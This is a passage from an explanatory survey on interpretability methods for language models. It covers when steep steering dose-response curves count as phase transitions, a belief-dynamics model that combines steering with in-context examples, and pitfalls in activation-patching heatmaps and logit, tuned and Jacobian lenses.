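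They also tested whether the basins are useful for choosing a dose. To steer Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, they chose a separate strength for each activation so that it would land at the least sensitive point of the neighbouring basin. On web text not used for tuning, the most probable next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. Choosing the best possible strength for every token would have reached 82.4%. The method uses only the geometry of the activations and still improves on the best fixed strength, but it was compared only with fixed strengths. Comparing it with a rule that adjusts the strength for each activation without using the basins would show how much of the gain depends on them.

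## When a sharp change deserves the name phase transition

Researchers often call the jump between two activation plateaus a phase transition, and some use the term for any steep part of a dose-response curve, though its meaning in physics is stricter. A phase transition would suggest that the model has two distinct modes of operation, whereas a steady internal change can produce a steep curve.

### What physicists mean by the term

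When water boils at sea level, its density falls abruptly by a factor of about 1,600. When iron is heated to 770 °C, its magnetisation shrinks smoothly to zero. Both are phase transitions. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that also work for neural networks. A phase is a regime in which a system's behaviour is qualitatively stable. The control parameter, such as temperature, moves the system between phases, and the order parameter, such as density or magnetisation, is a number that distinguishes the phases. At a phase transition, some quantity becomes non-analytic in the control parameter, which means that no power series describes it around that point. Jumps, corners and infinite slopes are all non-analytic.

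Strictly speaking, a phase transition happens only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system, the quantity that would change abruptly changes smoothly instead. A kettle of water contains so many molecules that the difference is undetectable, but it may be detectable in a network with a few thousand dimensions.

Lavie and colleagues show why size matters by writing the probability of each value q of the order parameter as:

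P(q) ∝ exp( −Λ s(q) )

Λ measures the size of the system, and s(q) is a cost, so values with a low cost are more probable. Suppose the cost has two low points, s₁ and s₂, each representing a possible state. Then:

P(state 2) / P(state 1) ≈ exp( Λ(s₁ − s₂) )

Suppose a state's probability is proportional to e^(−Λf), where Λ measures the system's size and f depends on the state and the control parameter. If f differs by 0.01 between two states, the state with the lower f is 1.1 times as likely when Λ is 10 and about 22,000 times as likely when Λ is 1,000. When the control parameter changes which state has the lower f, a large system therefore switches almost completely within a tiny range of that parameter. This is a first-order transition, like boiling.

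In a second-order transition, like the one in iron, a single low point moves. The simplest example has the cost:

s(q) = ½rq² + ¼uq⁴, with u positive

While r is positive, the minimum is at q = 0. When r becomes negative, the minimum splits into two, at q = ±√(−r/u). If u = 1, the positive solution is q = 0.01 at r = −0.0001 and q = 0.1 at r = −0.01. The order parameter q grows continuously from zero, but its slope at r = 0 is infinite.

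In the first-order formula, the log-odds of state 2 are Λ(s₁ − s₂). If s₁ − s₂ changes linearly with the control parameter, the probability of state 2 follows a logistic curve, the same S-curve that steering produces when the dose changes the log-odds linearly. A single curve therefore can't show whether a system has a phase transition, and one has to see how the curve changes as the system grows. In a first-order transition, the log-odds get steeper in proportion to Λ, and the width of the rise shrinks towards zero. In a crossover, which is a rapid but smooth change, the width stays finite however large the system becomes.

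Lavie and colleagues found both phase transitions and a crossover in a small attention network trained to copy the previous token. The control parameter was the amount of training data, so each point on their curves is a separately trained network. With softmax attention, which language models use, the loss dropped abruptly at about 300 training sequences, as the theory predicts for a first-order transition. With a simplified linear version, the network first learned to attend equally to every position, through a second-order transition. It then shifted towards copying through a crossover, which also visibly reduced the loss. These results make it plausible that training can involve real phase transitions, but they don't apply to intervention doses in a trained network.

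### Terms that are easy to confuse

| Term | What happens | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Phase transition | A quantity becomes non-analytic in the limit of a large system | The rise keeps narrowing towards zero width as the system grows |
| Crossover | A quantity changes quickly but smoothly | The rise keeps a finite width |
| Threshold | A quantity passes a cutoff | The quantity itself may be changing at a steady rate |
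| Tipping point | A stable state disappears, and feedback carries the system to another one | A small reversal of the change does not bring the old state back |
| Two-state behaviour | Repeated measurements fall into two clusters | A histogram has two peaks with little between them |

Several of these can occur together. A finite system close to a first-order transition shows two-state behaviour, because both states have an appreciable probability. Two clusters of results aren't enough to show a phase transition, though, since coin flips produce them too. A tipping point can occur in a single small system, even without a large-size limit, but it requires a process that unfolds over time. Thresholds are the most common of the five in language models, because scoring rules and greedy decoding impose cutoffs on quantities that change smoothly.

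### Can a single run have a phase transition?

In most language models, a curve computed from single runs must be analytic. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) points out that rescaling, attention, the usual nonlinear functions and the softmax are all analytic, so a model built from them is too. The paper's argument is about changes to the input, but it also applies to steering, which adds a multiple of a fixed vector. The curve of a logit or probability therefore has a finite slope at every dose, even where it looks very steep.

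Some older networks are exceptions because they use ReLU, a nonlinear function with a corner at zero, so their curves can have corners too. Mixture-of-experts models are another exception. They send each token to only a few of their many feed-forward networks, so a tiny change in dose can alter which ones the model selects and make the output jump discontinuously. That would be a threshold in the selection step, and it could happen in a model of any size.

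A researcher who calls a steep curve a phase transition has to say which quantity grows without limit. In physics it is usually the number of particles, but a language model has several candidates, including its depth, the length of its activation vectors and the amount of text in its context. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (Zhou, 2026) specifies the limit. It studies how many features one can switch on at once before unrelated features become active too. The control parameter is the number of features switched on divided by the number of dimensions. The paper derives a threshold for this ratio as the number of dimensions goes to infinity, assuming that features point in random directions. In tests with features from CLEVR, a set of images of simple coloured shapes, correlations between features made the breakdown come earlier. This is closer to the physicists' usage, but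 a threshold in the number of features does not imply a transition in the dose-response curve of any one feature.

The limit is harder to identify when the control parameter is model size. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports one transition in sampling temperature and another at about 7 billion parameters, above which models have abilities that smaller ones lack. The second would be a phase transition in the strict sense only if something other than the number of parameters grew without bound.

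### From a steep curve to a switched state

People who see a sharp jump often draw a conclusion about the model's internal state. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The output changes greatly over a small range of doses.
2. A gradual change inside the model would not produce such a result.
3. So the model has switched from one internal state to another.

The first premise depends on how the researcher made the plot. How steep a curve looks depends on the units of dose, the range of the axis and the sampling temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. Suppose that at T = 1 the log-odds are −4 + 2m at dose m. The probability then takes 2.2 units of dose to rise from 10% to 90%. At T = 0.1 the log-odds become −40 + 20m, and the same rise takes only 0.22 units. As T approaches zero, the curve approaches the vertical step of greedy decoding. Nothing inside the model changes between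 these plots, because the temperature acts only on its final logits.

A steep dose-response curve may reflect a switch inside the model, but its steepness alone is not enough to show this. The softmax turns a straight line in log-odds into an S-curve in probability, and a stack of mildly nonlinear layers can turn a gradual change in an early activation into a near-step at the output.

The conclusion needs evidence from inside the model, and Finlayson and colleagues offer some. They found that activations from real text occupy separate basins, with a region of high sensitivity between them, and they propose that steering works by moving activations from one basin to another. For steering between languages, they found basins for English, Chinese and Greek, with the English basin covering a much wider range of angles than the others.

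"Switching internal state" here means that the activation crosses from one basin into another. The sensitive region between basins has a finite width, so the crossing is rapid but continuous. Such a region usually lies between any two activations taken from ordinary text, so finding one along a steering path is not good evidence that the model has a special mode for the steered concept.

### The belief-dynamics model

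Bigelow and colleagues provide the clearest example of sharp-looking "phases" that come from a gradual change. Their model of belief dynamics, which predicted the S-curves described earlier, combines two ways of getting a language model to adopt a persona. One is steering, and the other is in-context learning, which here means filling the prompt with questions answered as the persona would answer them.

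They start from Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a belief. If c is the persona, c′ is its absence and x is the text of the prompt:

log( P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) ) = log( P(c) / P(c′) ) + log( P(x | c) / P(x | c′) )

The first term on the right is the log-odds before seeing any examples, and the second is the weight of the evidence. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier experiments had found that each additional example adds less than the one before, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply N by a discount of γN^(−α), which leaves γN^(1−α). (This α is a fitted constant, unrelated to the steering strength that other papers call α.) They then assume that steering with strength m adds the same amount, am, whatever the prompt contains. The result is:

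log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the number of examples needed at each steering strength:

N*(m) = ( −(am + b) / γ )^(1/(1−α))

With a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and 1 − α = 0.5, the log-odds are 2m − 6 + √N, and N* is (6 − 2m)². The model needs 36 examples to reach even odds without steering (m = 0), 16 at m = 1 and 4 at m = 2. The table gives the probability of an answer that fits the persona.

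| Examples N | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

Bigelow and colleagues draw tables like this as coloured maps, which they call phase diagrams. The curve N*(m) marks where the probability crosses 50%, and it separates a region of low probability from a region of high probability. In a physicist's phase diagram, something becomes non-analytic at the boundary, but nothing does here. At any fixed number of examples, the log-odds are a straight line in m with a slope of 2, so they cross zero at the same rate as they cross any other value.

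The paper's abstract refers to sudden and dramatic shifts from slight changes in the controls, but in the worked example, raising m by 0.1 from the boundary at m = 1 and N = 16 increases the probability from 50% to 55%. The slope also doesn't depend on the context length N, so N doesn't play the role that Λ plays in physics, at least along the steering axis.

The boundary looks different when N is on the axis. The probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 14 and 67 examples without steering, and between 3 and 38 at m = 1. The first rise is wider on an ordinary axis but narrower on a logarithmic one, because 67 is less than five times 14 while 38 is about twelve times 3. If we kept adding examples and steered harder against the persona to balance them, the rise would become arbitrarily narrow relative to N*, and the boundary would approach a true step. But balancing 10,000 examples here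 would take a steering strength of −47, and the formula described real models only for strengths between −3 and 3 at best.

#### How well the formula fits

The test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described earlier used 1,000 questions per persona, and the answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the rest. The five personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. The researchers tested 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and 29 steering strengths at layer 12. They sampled 100 sequences of examples for each prompt length and averaged the probability of the fitting answer at each steering strength. They then fitted the four constants to the resulting 725 averages for each persona.

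They repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing values. The correlation was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for the crossing points N*. The formula did nearly as well in Qwen-2.5-7B (0.98 for probabilities and 0.91 for crossing points) and Gemma-2-9B (0.97 for both). In Llama-3.1-70B the correlation for probabilities was again 0.98, although the larger model took on a persona after only a few examples. The correlation fell to 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

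The team also tried a task without personas. The model had to label the sentiment of financial sentences with the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped. It needed many more examples to learn this, but the correlation was still 0.96.

These correlations somewhat overstate the formula's accuracy. Many of the 725 averages lie on long plateaus close to 1, so a formula can score well by fitting the plateaus even if it is less accurate around the boundary. The 0.97 correlation for crossing points is more informative. Most of the strengths left out of the fit were also within 0.2 of one used in it, which makes them easier to predict by interpolation. A harder test would fit the constants to runs that used only steering or only examples, then predict the results of combining them.

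The experiments support the claim that the effects of steering and examples add in log-odds over a limited range. But a good fit also can't establish that steering changes the model's prior belief, as the paper proposes. The formula only adds the two effects, so we could equally call steering a kind of evidence.

Outside that range, the phase diagram can be misleading. At large steering strengths, the probability drifted to about 50% even with very long prompts, because the model was breaking down. On a coloured map, the cells for these strengths look the same as cells on the boundary between the two phases. The grid also had no strengths between 3 and 5, so it can't show exactly where the breakdown begins.

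The diagram is also smooth partly because the prompts are repetitive, with every example pointing the same way. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) instead gave a model stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate how happy or sad the story was. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, and steering the model towards happiness shifted their trajectory. A text like this has no single N*, because the next sentence may reverse the effect of the last.

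### Why plateau curves are different

The jump that Janiak and colleagues found between two prompts also appeared in the logit difference, so the layers between the intervention and the output must have created it. Plateaus that came only from the softmax would disappear on a plot of log-odds. The persona experiments and the plateau experiments can therefore produce similar plots for different reasons, and plotting the logit difference distinguishes them.

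We don't yet know whether the plateau jump is a crossover or the finite version of a phase transition. In the earlier example, where each layer doubles the steepness, the rise takes up only about a thousandth of the range after ten layers. With infinitely many layers it would be a true step, so depth would be the system size that has to grow. Real models behave like this to some extent. When Janiak and colleagues intervened after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, leaving fewer layers to sharpen the curve, the jump was gentler but still clear.

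They also found steeper jumps in larger models. But three sizes of Qwen2 and two of OLMo are too few to tell whether the slope would keep increasing or level off, so "sharp crossover" is the safer description for now.

### Testing a sharp curve

A reader with the data behind a plot can start to narrow down the cause of a jump by replotting the data in log-odds. If a sharp bend remains, it must come from something earlier in the model or from how the researchers combined their data.

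The last possibility is easy to overlook, because the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds are exactly 4(m − 1) on one prompt and 4(m − 3) on another:

| Dose m | Log-odds, first prompt | Log-odds, second prompt | Mean probability | Log-odds of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −12 | 0.009 | −4.7 |
| 1 | 0 | −8 | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | 0.50 | 0 |
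| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 0.99 | 4.7 |

For each prompt, the log-odds plotted against dose form a straight line with a slope of 4. The log-odds of the mean probability rise by 3.6 over the first unit of dose, 1.1 over each of the next two and 3.6 over the last. Averaging causes all of the bends, so the log-odds should be plotted separately for each prompt.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a jump. If each prompt's log-odds rise by 10 per unit of dose, its probability climbs from 10% to 90% within 0.44 units. But if the midpoints of these curves vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the mean probability takes about 2.6 units to make the same climb. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their smooth curves to averages over 100 sequences, so single prompts may flip more abruptly than those curves show.

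A median hides variation in the dose at which prompts flip. If nine prompts flip their answers at doses of 1, 1.25, 1.5 and so on up to 3, the median makes a single jump at 2. This correctly shows that individual prompts flip sharply, but wrongly suggests that they all flip at the same dose. Neither a mean nor a median can be steeper at any dose than the steepest curve that went into it, so a very steep average does show that at least some prompts respond steeply.

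A finer grid of doses can show whether a jump has a measurable width. Janiak and colleagues used 50 doses, spaced about 0.02 apart, so any narrower rise would look vertical in their plots. In a dense model, adding enough doses should always reveal intermediate values within the jump. If a gap remains, the likely causes are a hard threshold in the scoring, a change in which experts the model selects, or limited numerical precision, none of which indicates a phase transition.

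The most direct test is to measure the slope of the log-odds on single prompts in models of different sizes, and see whether the width of the rise shrinks towards zero as size increases. Doses have to be in relative units, because otherwise a change in the length of the activations could look like a change in sharpness. Ideally the models would differ in only one respect, such as depth, but released models of different sizes usually differ in several. Slopes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 in a series of increasingly large models would suggest a transition in the limit, while slopes that level off, such as 2, 3, 3.4 and 3.5, would suggest a crossover.

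Finally, one can check whether a continuous measurement, such as the log-odds or the position of a later activation along some direction, forms two clusters near the midpoint of the curve. If the model has two distinct states, most values should tend to fall near one of two points, with few in between. A gradual change should give a single cluster that moves as the dose increases. Yes-or-no answers are useless here because they form two clusters in either case.

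The meaning of clusters also depends on what varies between the measurements. A single run with a fixed prompt and dose gives one set of logits, so any clusters must come from different prompts or from sampling several replies. Clusters across prompts may mean only that the model's behaviour has already changed on some prompts and not on others. Clusters of replies to one prompt are more interesting, but sampling can create them if an early word commits the model to one kind of answer. For instance, replies from models that resist steering can divide into those that stayed off topic and those that recovered.

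Physicists also look for growing fluctuations, which signal an approaching second-order transition. Yes-or-no answers show this growth whether or not there is a transition. If the probability of a "yes" is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 on every S-curve.

### Hysteresis needs memory

First-order transitions often show hysteresis, meaning the outcome depends on the direction of the change. Very pure water can stay liquid below 0 °C as it cools, but ice melts at 0 °C as it warms. A researcher might look for hysteresis in a language model by raising a steering dose until the behaviour flips, then lowering it to see whether it flips back at a different dose.

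A single forward pass can't show hysteresis. Its output depends only on the prompt, the weights and the current dose, so a run at m = 2 gives the same logits whether the previous run was at 1 or 3. Hysteresis requires a record of the past, which in ordinary generation is the text already written and the stored activations used to compute later tokens. If a behaviour continued after the steering stopped, the cause could be that text or a second stable internal state. Pasting the steered text into a fresh, unsteered run could help separate these explanations. If the behaviour continues there, the text alone is enough to explain it.

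Jones studied a system with a different kind of memory. At each step, he averaged the input vectors, or embeddings, of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and fed the model this average instead of a single chosen token. The prompt stayed fixed, and each new average replaced the previous one. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, this loop sometimes settled into repeating a short text and sometimes never settled. He steered the model with a direction derived from philosophical sentences, and the added vector was only 6 to 8% as long as a typical activation.

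Jones mapped the same range of steering strengths and temperatures eight times to check whether the outcome depended on history. In four maps, every run started from a fixed state. The other four swept across the range, starting each run from the final state of the neighbouring run. The loops fell mainly into two families, one producing text that began with "The" and the other with "is". Both families were possible at 9,675 of the 49,152 settings, or about a fifth, so the starting state determined which one appeared there.

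A boundary on a map of such a loop may therefore not be a tipping point. Jones examined eight places where runs from the usual starting state changed from one family to the other. At two of them, both families were stable on both sides, so the boundary showed only which family that starting state led to. At two others, one family came to an end, which is a tipping point in the sense used here. He could not resolve the remaining four. Ordinary generation differs from this loop because its context keeps growing, so a separate experiment would have to test whether it has coexisting states of this kind.

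## Heatmaps of layers, positions and doses

A dose-response curve describes an intervention at one place in the model. A heatmap shows many places at once as coloured cells, usually with layers along one axis and token positions or doses along the other. Heatmaps that decode unmodified activations can look almost identical to those in which each cell shows the result of a separate experiment.

### What one cell means

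A logit lens map needs only one ordinary run of the model. Researchers take the state h at every layer and position and apply the model's own final steps to it:

lens(h) = softmax( unembedding applied to rescaled(h) )

Each cell shows the most probable token, and its colour usually shows that token's probability. This is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing. Those layers do change the prediction, so a token that ranks first at layer 10 may no longer be a likely prediction at the final layer. Lincroft and colleagues also warn that later layers may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

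*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025), a tool for drawing such maps, lets users switch the colour to show entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, or the relative contribution of attention or the MLP. The tool calculates that contribution from the lengths of vectors, so a component that adds a long vector gets a strong colour even if that vector has little effect on later layers.

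One of the tool's examples shows how a map can suggest an experiment. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had to reverse the number 13843234 and wrote 43234381, with the 8 and the last 3 in the wrong order. At the position of the error, the map of MLP outputs showed an 8 in the fourth-to-last layer, although the model wrote 3. When Brunello and colleagues inserted the vector for "8" into the state there, the model wrote 432348313, which is the correct answer followed by an extra 3. The insertion shows that a change at that place can correct the digit, but not that the original mistake began there.

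The colours in a patching map show how far each patch moved the answer from the target prompt's towards the source prompt's. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise this effect with the logit difference (LD) between the two answers:

effect = (LD after patching − LD on target prompt) / (LD on source prompt − LD on target prompt)

An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means that it fully reproduced the source run's logit difference. The table uses invented numbers for a model with 40 layers. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 5 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −3 on the Colosseum prompt, so the denominator is 8. Each entry gives the logit difference after patching, followed by the normalised effect.

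| Position patched | Layer 5 | Layer 20 | Layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the landmark | 4.2 (0.90) | 3.0 (0.75) | −2.6 (0.05) |
| "city" | −3.0 (0.00) | −2.6 (0.05) | −3.4 (−0.05) |
| "of" | −3.0 (0.00) | −1.0 (0.25) | 4.6 (0.95) |

The large effects move from the landmark to the last position, which suggests that attention carried the information there somewhere between layers 5 and 35. The nine effects add up to 2.9 because the map measures the same information at several points on its way through the model, so they are not shares of a total.

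The model switches from "Rome" to "Paris" when the logit difference passes zero, at an effect of 0.375 in this example. If the two prompts had logit differences of 1 and −7, it would switch at an effect of 0.875. Cells of the same colour in different maps can therefore represent different answers.

A layer-by-dose map shows how the response to steering depends on layer and strength. In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) add a steering vector at one layer and read the result at another, using the logit lens for intermediate layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so there are 66 pairs in which the reading layer comes after the injection layer. With 41 doses from −10 to 10, each behaviour gives 2,706 values. Ismail and colleagues plot them as curves, but the same values could fill a grid for each injection layer, with a row for each reading layer and a column for each dose.

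Their main example is reassurance. The model chooses between a comforting reply, labelled A, and an unsupportive one, labelled B, and the measured response is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". When the researchers added the vector at layer 0, this difference rose steeply with the dose at layer 1 but only gently at layer 11. They conclude that the model encodes reassurance early and later dilutes it.

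The curves don't settle that. A reading at layer 1 applies the unembedding to a state that later layers have yet to change, so only a reading at the last layer shows the model's actual output. The residual stream also tends to grow from layer to layer, so a vector added at the start makes up a shrinking share of it, whatever the vector represents. The comforting reply was always option A, so the vector may also partly encode the letter. The random and orthogonal vectors that Ismail and colleagues used as controls can't test for this, but swapping the labels in half of the examples would.

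They also report "tipping points" (thresholds, in the terms used earlier), the doses at which the preferred reply changes. One is close to zero, which means only that the unsteered model had almost no preference at that layer.

### How the choices change a patching map

Meng and colleagues (2022) popularised patching maps with a method they called causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for a subject such as "The Space Needle", which stopped the model from completing a fact about it correctly, and then restored activations from the clean run to see which ones brought back the right answer. For MLPs, they restored several adjacent layers at a time and measured the probability of the right answer. The largest effects were in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

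Zhang and Nanda tested how much such a result depends on the method. They replaced the noise with a matched prompt, as in the Colosseum example, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The MLP effects had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with matched prompts, and across different settings it was two to five times lower. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, though, matched prompts gave the sharper picture.

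Part of the difference may arise because noise creates internal states that did not occur in training. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads, known as name movers, copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Matched prompts that swapped the roles of the two names produced the same pattern with the names reversed, while noise split the attention almost evenly between them (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers brought the normalised logit difference back fully with matched prompts (1.04), but only to 0.49 with noise. This is good evidence that noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information, although it comes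 from one task in a small model.

The choice between probability and logit difference also changes how the heatmap looks. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers in the invented grid. If we normalise their probabilities in the same way as the logit differences, the effect of 0.75 becomes 0.96 and the effect of −0.05 becomes −0.02, so bright cells get brighter and a cell with a negative effect almost disappears.

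In GPT-2 XL, the choice of metric could change which part of the subject looked more important. With noise, Zhang and Nanda found that the effects at the subject's last token added up to 1.74 times those at its middle tokens when they used probability, but only 0.77 times when they used the logit difference. With matched prompts, the ratios were 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference.

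Probability can also hide components that *reduce* the right answer's chances. Head 11.10 in GPT-2 small (layer 11, head 10, both counted from zero) makes the model less likely to give the right name. On the matched prompts, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching the head lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of the detection cutoff of two standard deviations from the mean. The logit difference has no such floor, and the head was detected when it was used. It also cancels out the effect of any component that raises the logits of all names equally. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend it, along with matched prompts where suitable ones exist.

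Patching a window of several layers usually gives a more striking map than patching one layer at a time. Zhang and Nanda found that patching layers together gave a higher peak than adding up their single-layer effects, by a factor of 1.40 for windows of three layers, 1.75 for five and 1.59 for ten. The layers in a window may do something together that none does alone, or the patch may keep altered information from passing through. Either way, the result can't be attributed to any single layer. Windows also blur the map. Neighbouring cells in a five-layer map share four layers, so one influential layer would produce a bright band five cells wide.

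Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts, so even the choice of which words to change affects the map. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", most of their methods missed two or all three of the name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost all of the methods found all three.

### Colour and its zero point

A map of normalised effects should use a neutral colour for 0, one hue for positive effects and another for negative ones. If a single hue runs from the smallest value to the largest, the colour for "no effect" depends on the most negative value. A neutral colour at 0 would be misleading for raw logit differences, where 0 means the two answers are equally likely. In the invented grid, a patch that did nothing would appear as −3.

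Heatmaps meant for comparison need the same colour scale. If each map scales its colours to its own maximum, one that peaks at 0.05 looks as dramatic as one that peaks at 0.95. Cutting off the scale at 1 hides which patches overshoot the source run.

Normalised effects become unstable when the source and target runs barely differ. Suppose a patch moves the logit difference by 4 out of a possible 8 on one pair of prompts, and by 0.4 out of a possible 0.2 on another. The normalised effects are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25. Dividing the total movement by the total possible movement instead gives 0.54. This stops a pair with almost no contrast from dominating the map. Leaving out such pairs before patching has a similar benefit.

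### A bright cell is not an address

A bright cell does not necessarily show where the model stores a fact or where to change it. Meng and colleagues used averaged tracing maps to choose which layers to edit with ROME, a method that alters the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly to test whether tracing predicts where edits succeed.

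Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance was left unexplained, but tracing never accounted for more than another 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from an artificial task that used the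 same noisy inputs as tracing.

These results are compatible with the tracing maps. A bright cell shows that an activation carried useful information during one run, whereas an edit changes weights, and later layers may respond to the edited information wherever it enters. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact, so an edit in one can override what others contribute. They still credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token matters, and ROME's edits also work better there than at other tokens. The evidence comes from short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

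Editing works well at layers 4 to 9, but for many individual facts the tracing effect was largest elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Averaging across facts helped hide this mismatch, because the average effect is largest in early layers and so seemed to agree with the editing results.

### Dark cells and backups

A dark cell is weak evidence that a component does nothing, because another component may compensate when it is disabled. Other heads can make up around 70% of the contribution of certain disabled heads. Suppose head A normally adds 3 to the logit difference and head B adds nothing, but B adds 2.1 when A is disabled. A map made by disabling one head at a time would show an effect of 0.9 for A, less than a third of its normal contribution, and zero for B, despite its backup role. Disabling both heads would lower the logit difference by the full 3.

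Researchers can look for backups by disabling components in pairs. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make a manageable 10,296 pairs, but larger models or groups of three soon produce too many combinations to test. Disabling only the brightest component, redrawing the map and seeing which cells brighten takes less computation. Patching in both directions, as described earlier, also helps, since a component with a backup may show up in only one direction.

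### Adding doses and prompts

A standard patching map shows only the full dose, and many steering maps show only one strength. Suppose steering at layer 10 produces a behaviour in 10%, 80% and 20% of replies at relative doses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, while steering at layer 20 produces it in 30%, 50% and 70% at the same doses. Layer 10 looks better on a map drawn at 0.3, but layer 20 looks better on a map drawn at either of the other doses. No single-dose map can show that the effect at layer 10 rises and then falls while the effect at layer 20 keeps growing.

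Small maps at several doses, shown side by side on one colour scale, solve most of this problem. The doses should be relative, for the reasons given earlier. A complete sweep of 40 layers, 10 positions and 9 doses takes 3,600 runs for one prompt. Drawing a coarse map first and then plotting full curves for a few cells is usually enough. Those cells should include some dark ones, in case the first dose was too small to show an effect there.

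Researchers also need to repeat the map on other prompts. Because prompts differ in length, they line up positions by role, such as "last token of the subject", and average the effects. The average should come with a measure of spread, or a second map showing the share of prompts on which each cell had a sizeable effect. An average effect of 0.2 could mean 0.2 on every prompt, or 1 on a fifth of them and 0 on the rest.

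Large maps are also more likely to contain cells that are bright by chance. If the effects of 144 heads were normally distributed noise, about seven would lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. This doesn't seem to have misled Zhang and Nanda, since all the heads they detected belonged to a circuit that other researchers had already identified. Without such a check, researchers should measure the effects of the brightest cells again on new prompts.

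### Raw and fitted readouts

The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers represent tokens along the same directions as the final layer, which training does not guarantee. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed from each other by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

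Brunello and colleagues use a simple fix that needs no training. States in early layers often resemble input tokens, so the tool decodes them mainly with the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and shifts steadily towards the unembedding matrix in later layers. This makes the heatmap more readable in models where the two matrices differ, but some of the apparent progress from input word to predicted word then comes from the changing decoder.

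The tuned lens fits a correction for each layer, a matrix A and a constant vector b:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to make the result match the model's final predictions, using 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every depth. Directions that strongly affected its readout also tended to affect the model's output. A lens fitted to one model also worked well on a fine-tuned version of it, which reduces the training needed.

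The tuned lens's accuracy at predicting the model's output can make it less useful for studying intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt where the model has to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its bias term b, which is the same for every input. Low perplexity in those layers may mean only that the lens has learned which tokens are common.

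Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens instead. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, in this case showing how a small change in each number of an intermediate state would change each number of the final state. They average it over about a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂(final state at position t′) / ∂(state at position t), for t′ at or after t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax( unembedding applied to rescaled(Jh) )

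If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Unlike a cell in a logit-lens heatmap, a cell here shows which words a state like this tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. On the Mars prompt, the readout went from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but below 58% of the depth it found only fragments of words.

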